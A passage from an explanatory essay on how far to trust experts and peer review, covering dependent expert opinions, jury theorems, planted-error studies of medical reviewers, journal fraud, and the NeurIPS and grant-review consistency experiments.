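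If the second specialist copies the first, she endorses all 410 formulas that the first endorsed, and the editor's confidence stays at 0.66. If she copies half the time and judges for herself the other half, she endorses 95 percent of the sound formulas among them and 60 percent of the unsound ones, which raises the editor's confidence to 0.75.

| How the second specialist forms her verdict | Endorses, if the formula is sound and the first endorsed it | Endorses, if it is unsound and the first endorsed it | Chance that the formula is sound after both endorse |
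|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Copies half the time | 95% | 60% | 75% |
| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Agrees 80% of the time, whatever the truth | 80% | 80% | 66% |

Goldman derived the general rule behind this table. Call the experts X and Y. The strength of their joint endorsement depends on how much more likely it is if H is true than if H is false, and that ratio splits into two parts:

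[P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not-H)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses and H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses and not-H)]

The first part is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and comes from X alone. The second part measures what Y adds. It is 1/1 for a copier and 0.8/0.8 for someone who agrees with X 80 percent of the time regardless of the truth. Both equal 1, so Y's opinion leaves the product at 4.5. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X, and concludes that a reflector's opinion has no value to anyone who already knows X's. This holds even for a perfect copier, who is exactly as reliable as X. Goldman was objecting to a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in which each person whose opinion deserves some respect moves the listener further towards it, so a guru with a thousand clones moves the listener much further than a guru alone.

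Y's endorsement adds evidence to X's only if Y is more likely to endorse a claim X has endorsed when it is true than when it is false. She could meet this condition by running her own experiment, or by listening to X's reasons, thinking of objections X never considered, and finding that those objections fail.

Copying makes a specialist's agreement weaker evidence, but it doesn't weaken her dissent. If the specialist who copies half the time rejects a formula that the first specialist endorsed, she must have judged it herself, so her rejection counts in full. When she judges for herself, she rejects 10 percent of sound formulas and 80 percent of unsound ones, so her rejection would cut the editor's confidence from 0.66 to 0.19. An editor who suspects that a referee tends to follow a famous colleague can discount the referee's approval, but should take a rejection very seriously.

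Experts' opinions can also depend on each other without any copying. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two ways of telling a chick's sex, one from how it moves its head and one from its strut. Each is 90 percent reliable, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges by head movement and says the chick is female. Millions of people judge by strut and say it is male. An onlooker should still think the two answers equally likely, because the millions all rely on one method, which is no more reliable than Dawn's. Barnett concludes that the weight of agreement depends on whether you could have predicted it, and that a second opinion adds nothing if the first lets you predict it with certainty.

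John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could presume experts to be independent unless she had evidence otherwise. Goldman thought this unsafe, because two people in one field have very often learned from the same third person. The novice also cannot simply back the larger side, since a smaller group may be more reliable and more independent. Goldman would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists. But experts can share a source without copying it. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of this debate by Alves and Posselt, describes two specialists who read the same new book and separately come to accept its claim. Each brings her own expertise to the book, so hearing from both is better than hearing from one.

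### Coady's reply

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. He argues that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He also gives a qualified defence of siding with the greater number.

Followers may, for example, have chosen carefully whom to follow. Barnett reports that Lackey made an argument of this kind in 2013, and the dosing example can be adapted to it. Suppose there is an even chance that the first specialist is a fraud who endorses half of all formulas at random. Her endorsement then raises the editor's confidence only from 0.30 to 0.46. If a colleague who is excellent at spotting frauds then repeats her verdict, which he would do only if she were genuine, the editor's confidence rises to 0.66, even though the colleague has never looked at the formula.

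This example is consistent with Goldman's algebra. A genuine specialist's endorsements are more often correct than a fraud's, so the colleague is more likely to repeat a true endorsement than a false one, as Goldman requires. But the example weakens his case for ignoring disciples. If a guru's followers each examined several gurus before choosing this one, the number of followers is evidence about the guru. Once the editor knows that the specialist is genuine, though, another careful follower adds no further evidence.

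Coady also uses economists' work on information cascades, in which people make decisions one after another and each can see what the others chose. Suppose the specialists announce their verdicts publicly in turn, and each endorses the formula if she thinks it more likely sound than not. After two endorsements, the third specialist starts out 0.90 confident that the formula is sound. If her own examination suggests the formula is unsound, her confidence falls only to 0.52, so she endorses it anyway. Everyone after her does the same. A hundred endorsements would justify no more confidence than the first two, even though nobody has been lazy or irrational. Journals avoid this problem when referees report without seeing each other's verdicts.

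Separate reports do not help if everyone overlooks the same thing. *Value of Independence between Experts* argues that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept false hypotheses. By that reasoning, the editor would do better to ask a kidney physiologist and a statistician than two pharmacologists from the same department.

### From two referees to a crowd

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that vote by majority. It assumes that the question has a correct answer, that jurors vote independently given that answer, and that they are right more than half the time on average. A larger jury is then more likely to reach the right verdict, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows.

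If three judges decide independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, all three are right in 34.3 percent of cases and exactly two in 44.1 percent, so the majority is right in 78.4 percent. With five such judges, the majority is right in 83.7 percent. If two of the three judges copy the third, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time. If the judges are independent but each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right in 35 percent of cases, so adding judges makes the majority less reliable.

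In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) use the theorem to argue that journals consult too few people. If each juror is right 51 percent of the time, 100 jurors have about a 38 percent chance of reaching the wrong verdict and an 8 percent chance of a tie. With 100,000 jurors, the chance of a wrong verdict is around one in 10 billion. Arvan, Bright and Heesen want to replace review by one to three referees with a system in which authors post papers online and anyone can review them, much as mathematicians and physicists already discuss preprints.

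Their argument is aimed at people who trust journals. Refereeing can pick out good papers only if referees do better than chance and broadly agree about what makes a paper good. Those are two of Condorcet's assumptions, so a defender of journals already accepts them and need only add that reviewers judge independently to conclude that more reviewers are better. Public reviews could give a paper more reviewers without anyone working harder, because the reviews would accumulate. Today, when a journal rejects a paper, the next journal normally ignores the earlier reports.

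Arvan and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem that are closer to real reviewing. In one, reviewers give scores that vary around the paper's true quality. With n independent reviewers, the variance of the average score is the variance of a single score divided by n. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of the average is about 1.4 points with two reviewers and 0.7 with eight. In another version, reviewers value different features of a paper and each is biased. If the biases don't lean in any particular direction overall, they tend to cancel out as reviewers are added.

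Internet mobs would break these assumptions. Arvan and colleagues propose publishing the average score from recognised specialists beside the average from everyone, as the film site Rotten Tomatoes does with critics and audiences. Readers who saw a wide gap would know to look more closely, because it might come from a mob or from outsiders who had noticed groupthink among the specialists.

It is also unclear whether anyone would review less exciting papers. Arvan and colleagues admit that the evidence from mathematics and physics is anecdotal. They describe a 2007 preprint in which Garrett Lisi, a physicist without an academic post, claimed to have a "theory of everything". Other physicists discussed it on blogs and in further preprints until they agreed that it was flawed. But a paper with that title was bound to attract readers, while one on a formula for children's doses might attract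 none.

More seriously, people's errors do not always cancel out. Suppose that on one paper in ten, nearly every reader shares a mistaken assumption from the same training. The majority will be wrong about those papers however many people vote, so its accuracy cannot get much above 90 percent. AI models trained on much the same text might share errors in this way too.

Voting is also a bad way to judge the objection on page six. Perhaps 2 readers in 100 know enough about infants' kidneys to see the problem, and the other 98 would approve the paper. The theorem still holds, but it assumes that voters are better than chance, and on this question most are not. A crowd could still help by making it more likely that someone spots the flaw. If each reader independently has a 2 percent chance of spotting it, two referees have about a 4 percent chance of catching it between them, and 100 readers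 have about an 87 percent chance. But this helps only if whoever combines the reviews checks the lone objection instead of counting it as one vote. Critics of Lisi's theory wrote papers that other physicists could examine, so that case fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Condorcet's.

### How modest should you be?

Some people turn these results into a general rule of epistemic modesty. In its strongest form, the rule is that you should believe whatever an idealised consensus of the relevant experts would support, and give your own impression of the arguments no more weight than that of anyone else equally well informed. People are already modest in this way about small things. For example, if none of your neighbours has put the bins out, you probably have the wrong day. The strong rule applies the same attitude to politics, religion and science.

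Elga argues for part of it. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a horse race and disagree about who won. If you were entitled to be 70 percent confident in your own answer just because it was yours, then after many such disagreements you would be entitled to conclude that you were the better judge, without ever checking who had won. That is absurd, so you should give the two answers equal weight.

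Elga concedes that equal weight seems to require you to suspend judgement about nearly everything, because some people you respect will disagree with you on almost any controversial question. He also thinks the circumstances of a disagreement matter. If you work out that your share of a modest restaurant bill is $28 and your friend says $280, you may favour your own answer, because you would have said beforehand that an answer you found absurd was probably wrong. If your friend finds your answer equally absurd, you may no longer have that reason to favour it.

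Critics of strong modesty mostly accept that other people's opinions are evidence, but they object that the rule is hard to follow well. To apply it, you must first decide who the experts are, and that choice can settle the answer. Theologians mostly believe in God, philosophers mostly do not, and philosophers of religion mostly do. Someone with a preferred conclusion can pick the group that shares it. Subject knowledge may also be the wrong test. Some well-read generalists, identified through forecasting tournaments, often predict political events better than specialists do. A modest person could answer, without inconsistency, that she should then defer to the forecasters, but she would have to compare track records before deferring to anybody.

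Modesty also has limits, because if the person who has studied a question most defers to the consensus, the consensus loses its best source. If everyone defers, cascades of the kind Coady discusses become likely. Members of a community can reduce this danger by reporting separately what they concluded from the evidence alone and what they believe after hearing everyone else. The editor should ask her referees for the first. She can then defer as much as she likes in her own belief about the formula, since she has no independent judgement of infant kidneys for the community to lose.

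### Questions that deference leaves open

Suppose the editor defers perfectly and arrives at a probability of 0.66 that the formula is sound. Whether she should publish also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If she thinks publishing an unsound formula is as bad as rejecting a sound one, any probability above 0.5 is enough. If she thinks it is five times as bad, she needs more than five-sixths, about 0.83, and should reject the paper.

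Referees make the same comparison when they recommend acceptance or rejection. Two specialists who both put the chance at 0.66 could send opposite recommendations because one worries more about overdoses and the other about doctors who now have to guess. They know from their training how often overdoses kill, but that does not make them authorities on how much risk an infant should bear for the benefit of others. *What Do Experts Know* warns that such outside considerations can contaminate an expert's position, and that laypeople often mistake expertise in part of a question for expertise in all of it. The editor can partly separate referees' expertise from these value judgments by asking for a probability as well as a recommendation.

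She should also check that the experts have answered her question. The two referees who split over the formula could both be right, because a derivation can be valid even when it starts from a false assumption. In that case she has no disagreement to settle by counting or weighting opinions, and the favourable report gives her little reason to think the formula is safe. She could ask the favourable referee whether he checked the assumption about kidney clearance or took it as given.

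## What do peer reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

Suppose both of the editor's referees had approved the dosing formula without mentioning the assumption on page six. Their silence would reassure her only if referees usually notice serious flaws. Researchers have tested this at a few medical journals by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the referees reported.

### Manuscripts with planted errors

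In 1998, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues published one of the first tests of how many errors reviewers catch. They took a paper the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to the count.

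The same year, William Baxt and colleagues tested the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with an invented trial of a migraine drug. About two-thirds of the reviewers missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

In the largest test, which was also a trial of training, Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a one-day workshop, a package for study at home, or no training (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). The trial used three published reports of randomised trials. The researchers disguised each with a new title and added nine major and five minor errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), a later analysis, gives the average number of major errors that reviewers found in each paper.

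| Test | Reviewers who replied | Errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt, 1998 | 203 | 10 major | about 3.4 (34%) |
| *BMJ* training trial | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major per paper | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 (29% to 33%) |

Reviewers also differed a lot in how many errors they found. If all of them had the same 29 percent chance of spotting each major error in the first *BMJ* paper, the number each found would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives the actual figure as 1.9. This suggests that some reviewers were much more thorough than others, so an editor with two reports is relying partly on luck in which reviewers wrote them.

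Counting errors probably makes reviewers look worse than they are, because someone who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer of a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the journal wanted them. In the training trial, 70 percent of the reviewers who stayed in the study correctly recommended rejecting the first paper, although on average they had found fewer than three of its nine major errors.

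The evidence is also narrow. Elton found four studies of this kind, all published between 1998 and 2008 and all from the same two medical journals. Detection rates ranged from 15 to 34 percent. Reviewers in physics or economics might do better or worse. Researchers now run similar tests on AI reviewers.

### Why extra referees miss the same errors

If each referee finds 29 percent of the major errors, three referees would together find about 64 percent, because an error gets past all three with probability 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.36. This assumes that the referees work independently and that every error is equally easy to see.

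In all three papers, the *BMJ* reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to the groups in a trial, more often than any other error. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to count on reviewers to catch errors about a study's context, such as a poor justification for the study.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three of the nine errors are easy and each referee has a 67 percent chance of finding each one, while the other six are hard and the chance is 10 percent. Each referee still finds 29 percent of the errors on average. Three referees would find about 96 percent of the easy errors but only 27 percent of the hard ones, or 50 percent overall, compared with 64 percent if all the errors were equally easy to find. Ten referees would find 77 percent instead of 97. If the referees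 had also learned from the same teachers to overlook the same things, they would find even fewer.

The error in the assumption about infants' kidneys looks hard to catch, since a referee could approve the derivation without questioning the assumption. Suppose an editor sees an even chance that a paper like this has one major flaw, and suppose referees never report flaws that aren't there. If each referee would spot the flaw 29 percent of the time, two clean reports lower the chance of a flaw from 50 percent to about 34 percent. If each would spot it only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 45 percent.

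People also overlook errors that anyone could check. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave 260 readers a trial report containing 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not all be true. For example, the report said that 18.1 percent of a group of 200 patients had a certain characteristic, which would be 36.2 people. On average, readers missed 95 percent of the discrepancies, and 62 percent of readers found none. They were not acting as referees, but the researchers had asked them to look for discrepancies, without saying where or what kind. An editor who knows no pharmacology could find an impossible percentage with a calculator, so she does not have to leave that job to her referees.

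### Can journals train better referees?

Training helped the *BMJ* reviewers for a while. On the second paper, two to three months after training, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, compared with 2.96 for those who had attended the workshop and 3.14 for those given the home-study package. Editors rated the home-study group's reviews 0.29 points higher than the untrained group's on a five-point scale, which was below the 0.4-point difference the researchers had decided beforehand would matter to an editor. By the third paper, about six months later, the gap in errors had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for reviewers' starting scores and the number of comparisons.

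The effect on verdicts lasted longer. In the home-study group, 92 percent recommended rejecting the second paper and 91 percent the third, compared with 76 and 74 percent of untrained reviewers. Since all three papers deserved rejection, these results could mean that training improved reviewers' judgment or only that it made them harsher. The researchers would have needed to include some sound papers to tell which.

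Cochrane, an organisation that compiles evidence on health care, reviewed ten randomised trials of reviewer training in 2023. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. It reports, from one trial of 418 reviewers, that trained reviewers found slightly more errors, 3.25 out of nine compared with 2.7, but still missed almost six. Those figures match the results for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial, where Schroter and colleagues thought the benefit had faded. The two conclusions seem to differ because Cochrane combined the trained groups and compared raw averages.

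More personal training has not clearly done better. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) paired new reviewers with senior ones for their first three manuscripts. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combined trials of mentoring, feedback and workshops and found no effect on the quality of reports. However, the trials had inconsistent results, and dropouts may have distorted the results of all of them.

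There is conflicting evidence on whether editors can get better reviews by choosing referees for their qualifications. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted good ratings, although earlier research had linked long training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing. Editors' ratings are also a limited measure, because an editor who cannot judge a paper may not be able to tell whether a review of it is any good.

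### Errors that are not in the manuscript

A careful enough referee could find all the planted errors by reading the manuscript, but fraud often leaves no sign there. If the dosing paper's researchers had invented half of their blood samples, every line of the derivation could still be correct. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on statistics in research papers, points out that referees seldom have the data or the computer code, and would not realistically have time to check them anyway. A referee who sees only the paper may also have no reason to doubt an honest mistake, such as a relative risk of 1.07 typed as 1.70 among dozens of estimates. The referee of a long mathematical proof, by contrast, has all the evidence on the page but too much of it to check.

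John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, looked for false data in trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. He judged that false data appeared in 2 percent of the trials for which he saw only the manuscript, and in 44 percent of those for which he also had individual patients' records. Some of this gap arose because he asked for records when a trial already looked suspicious, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. An ordinary referee would have seen only the manuscript.

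Some unreliable papers contain visible clues. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compared 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones. The researchers counted contradictory statements without knowing which reports had been retracted. They found 348 in the retracted reports and 131 in the others. The median retracted report had four and the median unretracted report had none. Journals also retract papers for honest mistakes, so contradictions do not prove fraud, but they would give an editor a good reason to ask for the raw data.

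### Journals without real referees

These measurements apply only if a qualified person reads the manuscript. In 2013, John Bohannon, a correspondent for *Science*, tested whether that happens at open-access journals that charge authors a fee. He sent 304 of them versions of an invented paper, each claiming that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. The data plainly did not support the claim. By the time he stopped, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it.

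Only 106 journals showed any sign of reviewing the paper. Reviewers at 36 journals noticed scientific problems, and editors at 16 of those accepted the paper anyway. So even a competent referee can't keep a flawed paper out if the editor ignores the report.

Bohannon sent the paper only to open-access journals, because subscription journals take too long to reply, so his test cannot show that open-access journals are worse. It does show large differences among the journals he chose. Of the journals that reached a decision, 45 percent of those in a directory of open-access titles accepted the paper. The rate was 82 percent for journals whose publishers were on a well-known list of suspected predatory publishers, which take fees and do little or no review. Looking up the journal would therefore help the hospital committee, but not enough for it to take the label "peer reviewed" on trust.

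Some authors also arrange their own reviews. In 2014, the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers from the *Journal of Vibration and Control* after uncovering a ring that used false identities to review submissions. The largest known case involves Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021. Hindawi relied heavily on guest editors to run special issues. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or worthless papers, used those issues to get papers past compromised reviewers. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, and by May 2024 the total had passed 11,300.

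Editors can guard against this fraud by checking that a referee's email address belongs to the person named and by choosing at least one referee the authors did not suggest. Training referees would not have prevented it, because the people committing the fraud influenced who the referees were.

### The case for peer review

The planted-error tests used only bad manuscripts, so they also could not measure how often good ones are rejected. In 2015, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero studied such rejections by following 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. Papers that referees scored higher later received more citations, so the scores had some predictive value. But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to referees. However, citations measure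 attention rather than truth, and some authors may have improved their papers after rejection.

Review can also make a paper better. Elton cites a 1994 study at *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which papers improved on 34 of 35 measures, especially in how they discussed their limitations. Other researchers compared reports of clinical trials before and after review. At referees' request, authors had toned down conclusions in 27 cases, explained randomisation or blinding more clearly in another 27, and added 15 unplanned analyses. Unplanned analyses can do harm because they make it more likely that a chance result will look like a finding.

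*Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?* found that 57 percent of published papers did not describe the treatment in enough detail to repeat it. Reviewers and editors had missed most of these problems. Authors fixed about two-thirds of the ones that reviewers and editors raised, so they seem fairly willing to correct a paper once somebody points out a problem.

None of this shows how much better the literature is than it would be without review. An earlier Cochrane review, by Tom Jefferson and colleagues, looked for studies of that question and found none convincing. *Keep calm and carry on* quotes Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*: "if peer review was a drug it would never be allowed onto the market". He may be right, but regulators refuse drugs for lack of evidence as well as for evidence of failure, and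 the problem with peer review is mostly lack of evidence.

Peer review may also prevent errors before a paper is submitted. Authors who expect a specialist to read their work have a reason to check it first and to leave out claims they could not defend. Elton quotes a researcher who describes trying to sound interesting enough to get past the editor while avoiding claims that reviewers would reject. Planted-error tests could not measure this benefit because the experimenters added their errors after the authors had finished.

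Elton also argues that early expert judgement saves other scientists from wasting time. His examples include cold fusion, on which researchers wrote some 3,200 papers, and LK-99, which its discoverers announced online in 2023 as a room-temperature superconductor. Experts doubted LK-99 from the first day, but laboratories dropped other work to test it. The LK-99 case supports listening to experts more than it supports journals. The experts gave their opinion publicly within days, without an editor asking them, and people who wanted to believe in the material ignored them.

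### Searching for particular errors

Referees might find more errors if journals gave them narrower tasks. Statistics is an obvious place to start, because so many statistical errors survive ordinary review. *Statistical reviewing for medical journals* collected decades of surveys of published medical papers. The surveys defined errors differently, but together they pointed to a major problem and showed little sign of improving standards.

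In a randomised trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, adding a statistician to the usual referees improved the final papers. Suggesting a checklist to the usual referees made no clear difference. In a later trial, the journal sent some papers to an extra reviewer who compared them with published guidelines on what a report should contain. Of these papers, 43 percent improved, compared with 20 percent of papers that had only the usual review. However, the average gain in quality was small and may have been due to chance. Authors followed the extra reviewers' advice less closely than the ordinary referees'.

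Simply reminding reviewers to use a checklist does not seem to work. Cochrane found two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers asking them to check particular items. The reminders probably had little or no effect on how completely the papers reported their methods.

COBPeer, an online tool, goes further by taking reviewers through the items one at a time. In a 2019 study, early-career researchers who used it to examine reports of randomised trials caught 86 percent of incompletely reported items, compared with 20 percent for the journals' usual review. They also caught 61 percent of cases in which authors had switched the trial's main outcome, compared with 11 percent. Switching matters because authors can measure several outcomes and then present whichever one turned out well as the one they had planned to study.

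The tool's users must also have flagged many items that were in order, because they classified only about 71 percent of items correctly overall. An editor could tolerate these false alarms, since authors can answer an unnecessary query in a sentence. But COBPeer compares a paper with a list of what it should report or with the trial's registered plan. The list would prompt a referee to ask how the authors assigned patients to groups, but he would not learn from it that infants clear a drug differently from adults.

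Another approach is to pay people to look for errors after publication. ERROR, a project at the University of Bern that began in 2024, pays specialists up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check a published paper, with bonuses for the errors they find. Unlike most referees, they have a reason to keep looking after the first serious mistake. Authors get a payment for taking part and another if the check finds nothing serious. But the project needs their cooperation, and authors who invented their data are unlikely to agree to take part.

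## Would a second set of reviewers reach the same decision?

The editor's two referees disagreed about the dosing formula. Two other referees might both have approved it or both rejected it, but she would never find out, because journals rarely repeat a review with new referees. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested this by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Conferences in this field largely fill the role that journals fill elsewhere, with an area chair acting as editor.

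### Two committees for the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment when they chaired the 2014 conference. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and randomly split the reviewers into two groups, so that each of these papers had two area chairs and two sets of at least three reviewers. The area chairs knew which papers had a duplicate, but the reviewers did not. Four papers dropped out, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the other 166.

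| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 percent. The median guess in a forecasting contest held beforehand was around 30 percent. The same table drew attention when people looked only at the acceptances. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. So about half the papers at the conference would have been different with other reviewers. This estimate is rough because it rests on so few acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence think the share of accepted papers that would survive a second review could be anywhere from about 38 to 64 percent.

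Two committees that chose papers at random would also agree quite often, because both would reject most of them. Committee 1 accepted 25.9 percent of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 26.5 percent. At those rates, random choices would give both acceptances 0.259 × 0.265 = 6.9 percent of the time and both rejections 0.741 × 0.735 = 54.5 percent of the time. The committees would then agree on about 61 percent of papers and disagree on about 39 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the real committees with these random ones:

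κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) ≈ 0.33

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, so the committees got about a third of the way.

By 2021 the conference received more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers believed that its reviewing had become noisier. The organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, this time without telling either committee. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 percent, compared with 35.1 percent expected by chance. This gives a kappa of just under 0.35. The committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, with 99 in common. Each again rejected about half of what the other accepted, so growth had not visibly made the decisions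 less consistent.

The 23 percent figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Feilian Huang's *The Review Lottery* (2026) leaves these papers out and finds 203 disagreements among the remaining 764, or 26.6 percent, which lowers kappa to about 0.31. Authors were more likely to withdraw after bad reviews, so both sets of reviewers would probably have rejected many of the withdrawn papers, and the fairest figure lies between 23 and 26.6 percent.

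Huang counts these two experiments as the only direct measurements so far. To estimate disagreement at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, Huang fitted a statistical model to its public review scores from 2017 to 2025 and used it to simulate pairs of committees. The paired committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no robust trend over the years. The model probably underestimates disagreement. For the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it predicts 21.9 percent disagreement with four reviewers per committee, but the actual figure was 26.6 percent. One likely reason is that ICLR's public scores were recorded after reviewers had read one another's opinions.

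### What lay behind the splits

The 2021 organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the disagreement. They got answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48 percent of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 percent the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent the chair thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had missed an incorrect proof, or earlier work that was too similar, that the other had found. The conference eventually rejected four papers for fatal flaws after one committee had accepted them.

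For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts, each unanimously. Normally, the authors would have seen only one set of unanimous reports and had no reason to suspect that luck played a part.

Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as the sum of the quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. When they fitted this model to about 6,000 scores, the three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for harshness, about half of the remaining variance (1.27 out of 2.55) came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

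The personal share may well be larger. Averaging three reviewers should cancel much of it, so on these figures the two committees' average scores should have correlated at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this a good match for their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the correlation the model predicts between two single reviewers. Huang works backwards from the committees' 2021 correlation of 0.59 and finds that only 26 to 32 percent of the variation in a single reviewer's score was common to all reviewers.

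Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citation counts. Quality scores had no detectable correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05), and a weak but detectable one among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at recognizing strong ones. Some of this difference could arise because nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted citations better than quality scores did, perhaps because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts readers.

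### Why raising the bar makes outcomes more arbitrary

The 2021 results suggest that a conference would make its choices less reliable by accepting only the very best papers. Each committee recommended some papers for talks and other special slots. One chose 29 and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced about one in common.

Much of this disagreement follows from how selective the committees are. If two committees' scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.6, which is close to the 2021 figure, and each committee accepts its top quarter, they will share about 54 percent of their choices. If each accepts only its top 3 percent, they will share about 26 percent, even though the reviewers are just as good. Few papers score far above a very high cutoff. Most accepted papers only just clear it, many because they happened to draw a generous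 reviewer.

The real committees shared even less, about 11 percent. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing highlights is more subjective than scoring, because it depends partly on what a broad audience will find interesting. They also found that accepting the near misses too would not have helped much. Each committee would still have rejected about 43 percent of the other's list, which is no better relative to chance.

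Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time on whether the poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time on the top ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. The reviewers' scores differed more on the poorer applications, but both scores usually fell on the same side of the funding line.

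### Journals and grants

Agreement is low at journals too. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17. That is about half the NeurIPS figure, but it measures agreement between individual reviews, while the NeurIPS figure measures agreement between decisions that each drew on several reviews.

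The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of American medical research. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications under a close copy of the agency's procedure. They found no agreement about the applications' quality, and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. In the news report *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Hamilton (2018) quotes one of the researchers on a possible reason. Each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

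In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) caution against reading too much into the zero, because the experiment used only top-quality applications. Researchers usually measure reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between applications. If reviewers' personal opinions and the quality of the applications each have a variance of 1, reliability is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the funder looks only at excellent applications, whose quality has a variance of 0.1, reliability with the same reviewers falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09. Those reviewers could still be quite good at telling excellent applications from poor ones.

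A narrow range of quality can also make reviewers look more consistent than they are. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among experts judging proposals for a European fellowship scheme, and suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal gets a high mark, two experts will give similar marks even if they would rank the proposals differently.

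A much larger set of ordinary reviews gives a steadier picture. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. At the Foundation Dam, a single review had a reliability of 0.18, and at the Norwegian Cancer Society 0.29. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* independent reviews, if each has reliability *r*:

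*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

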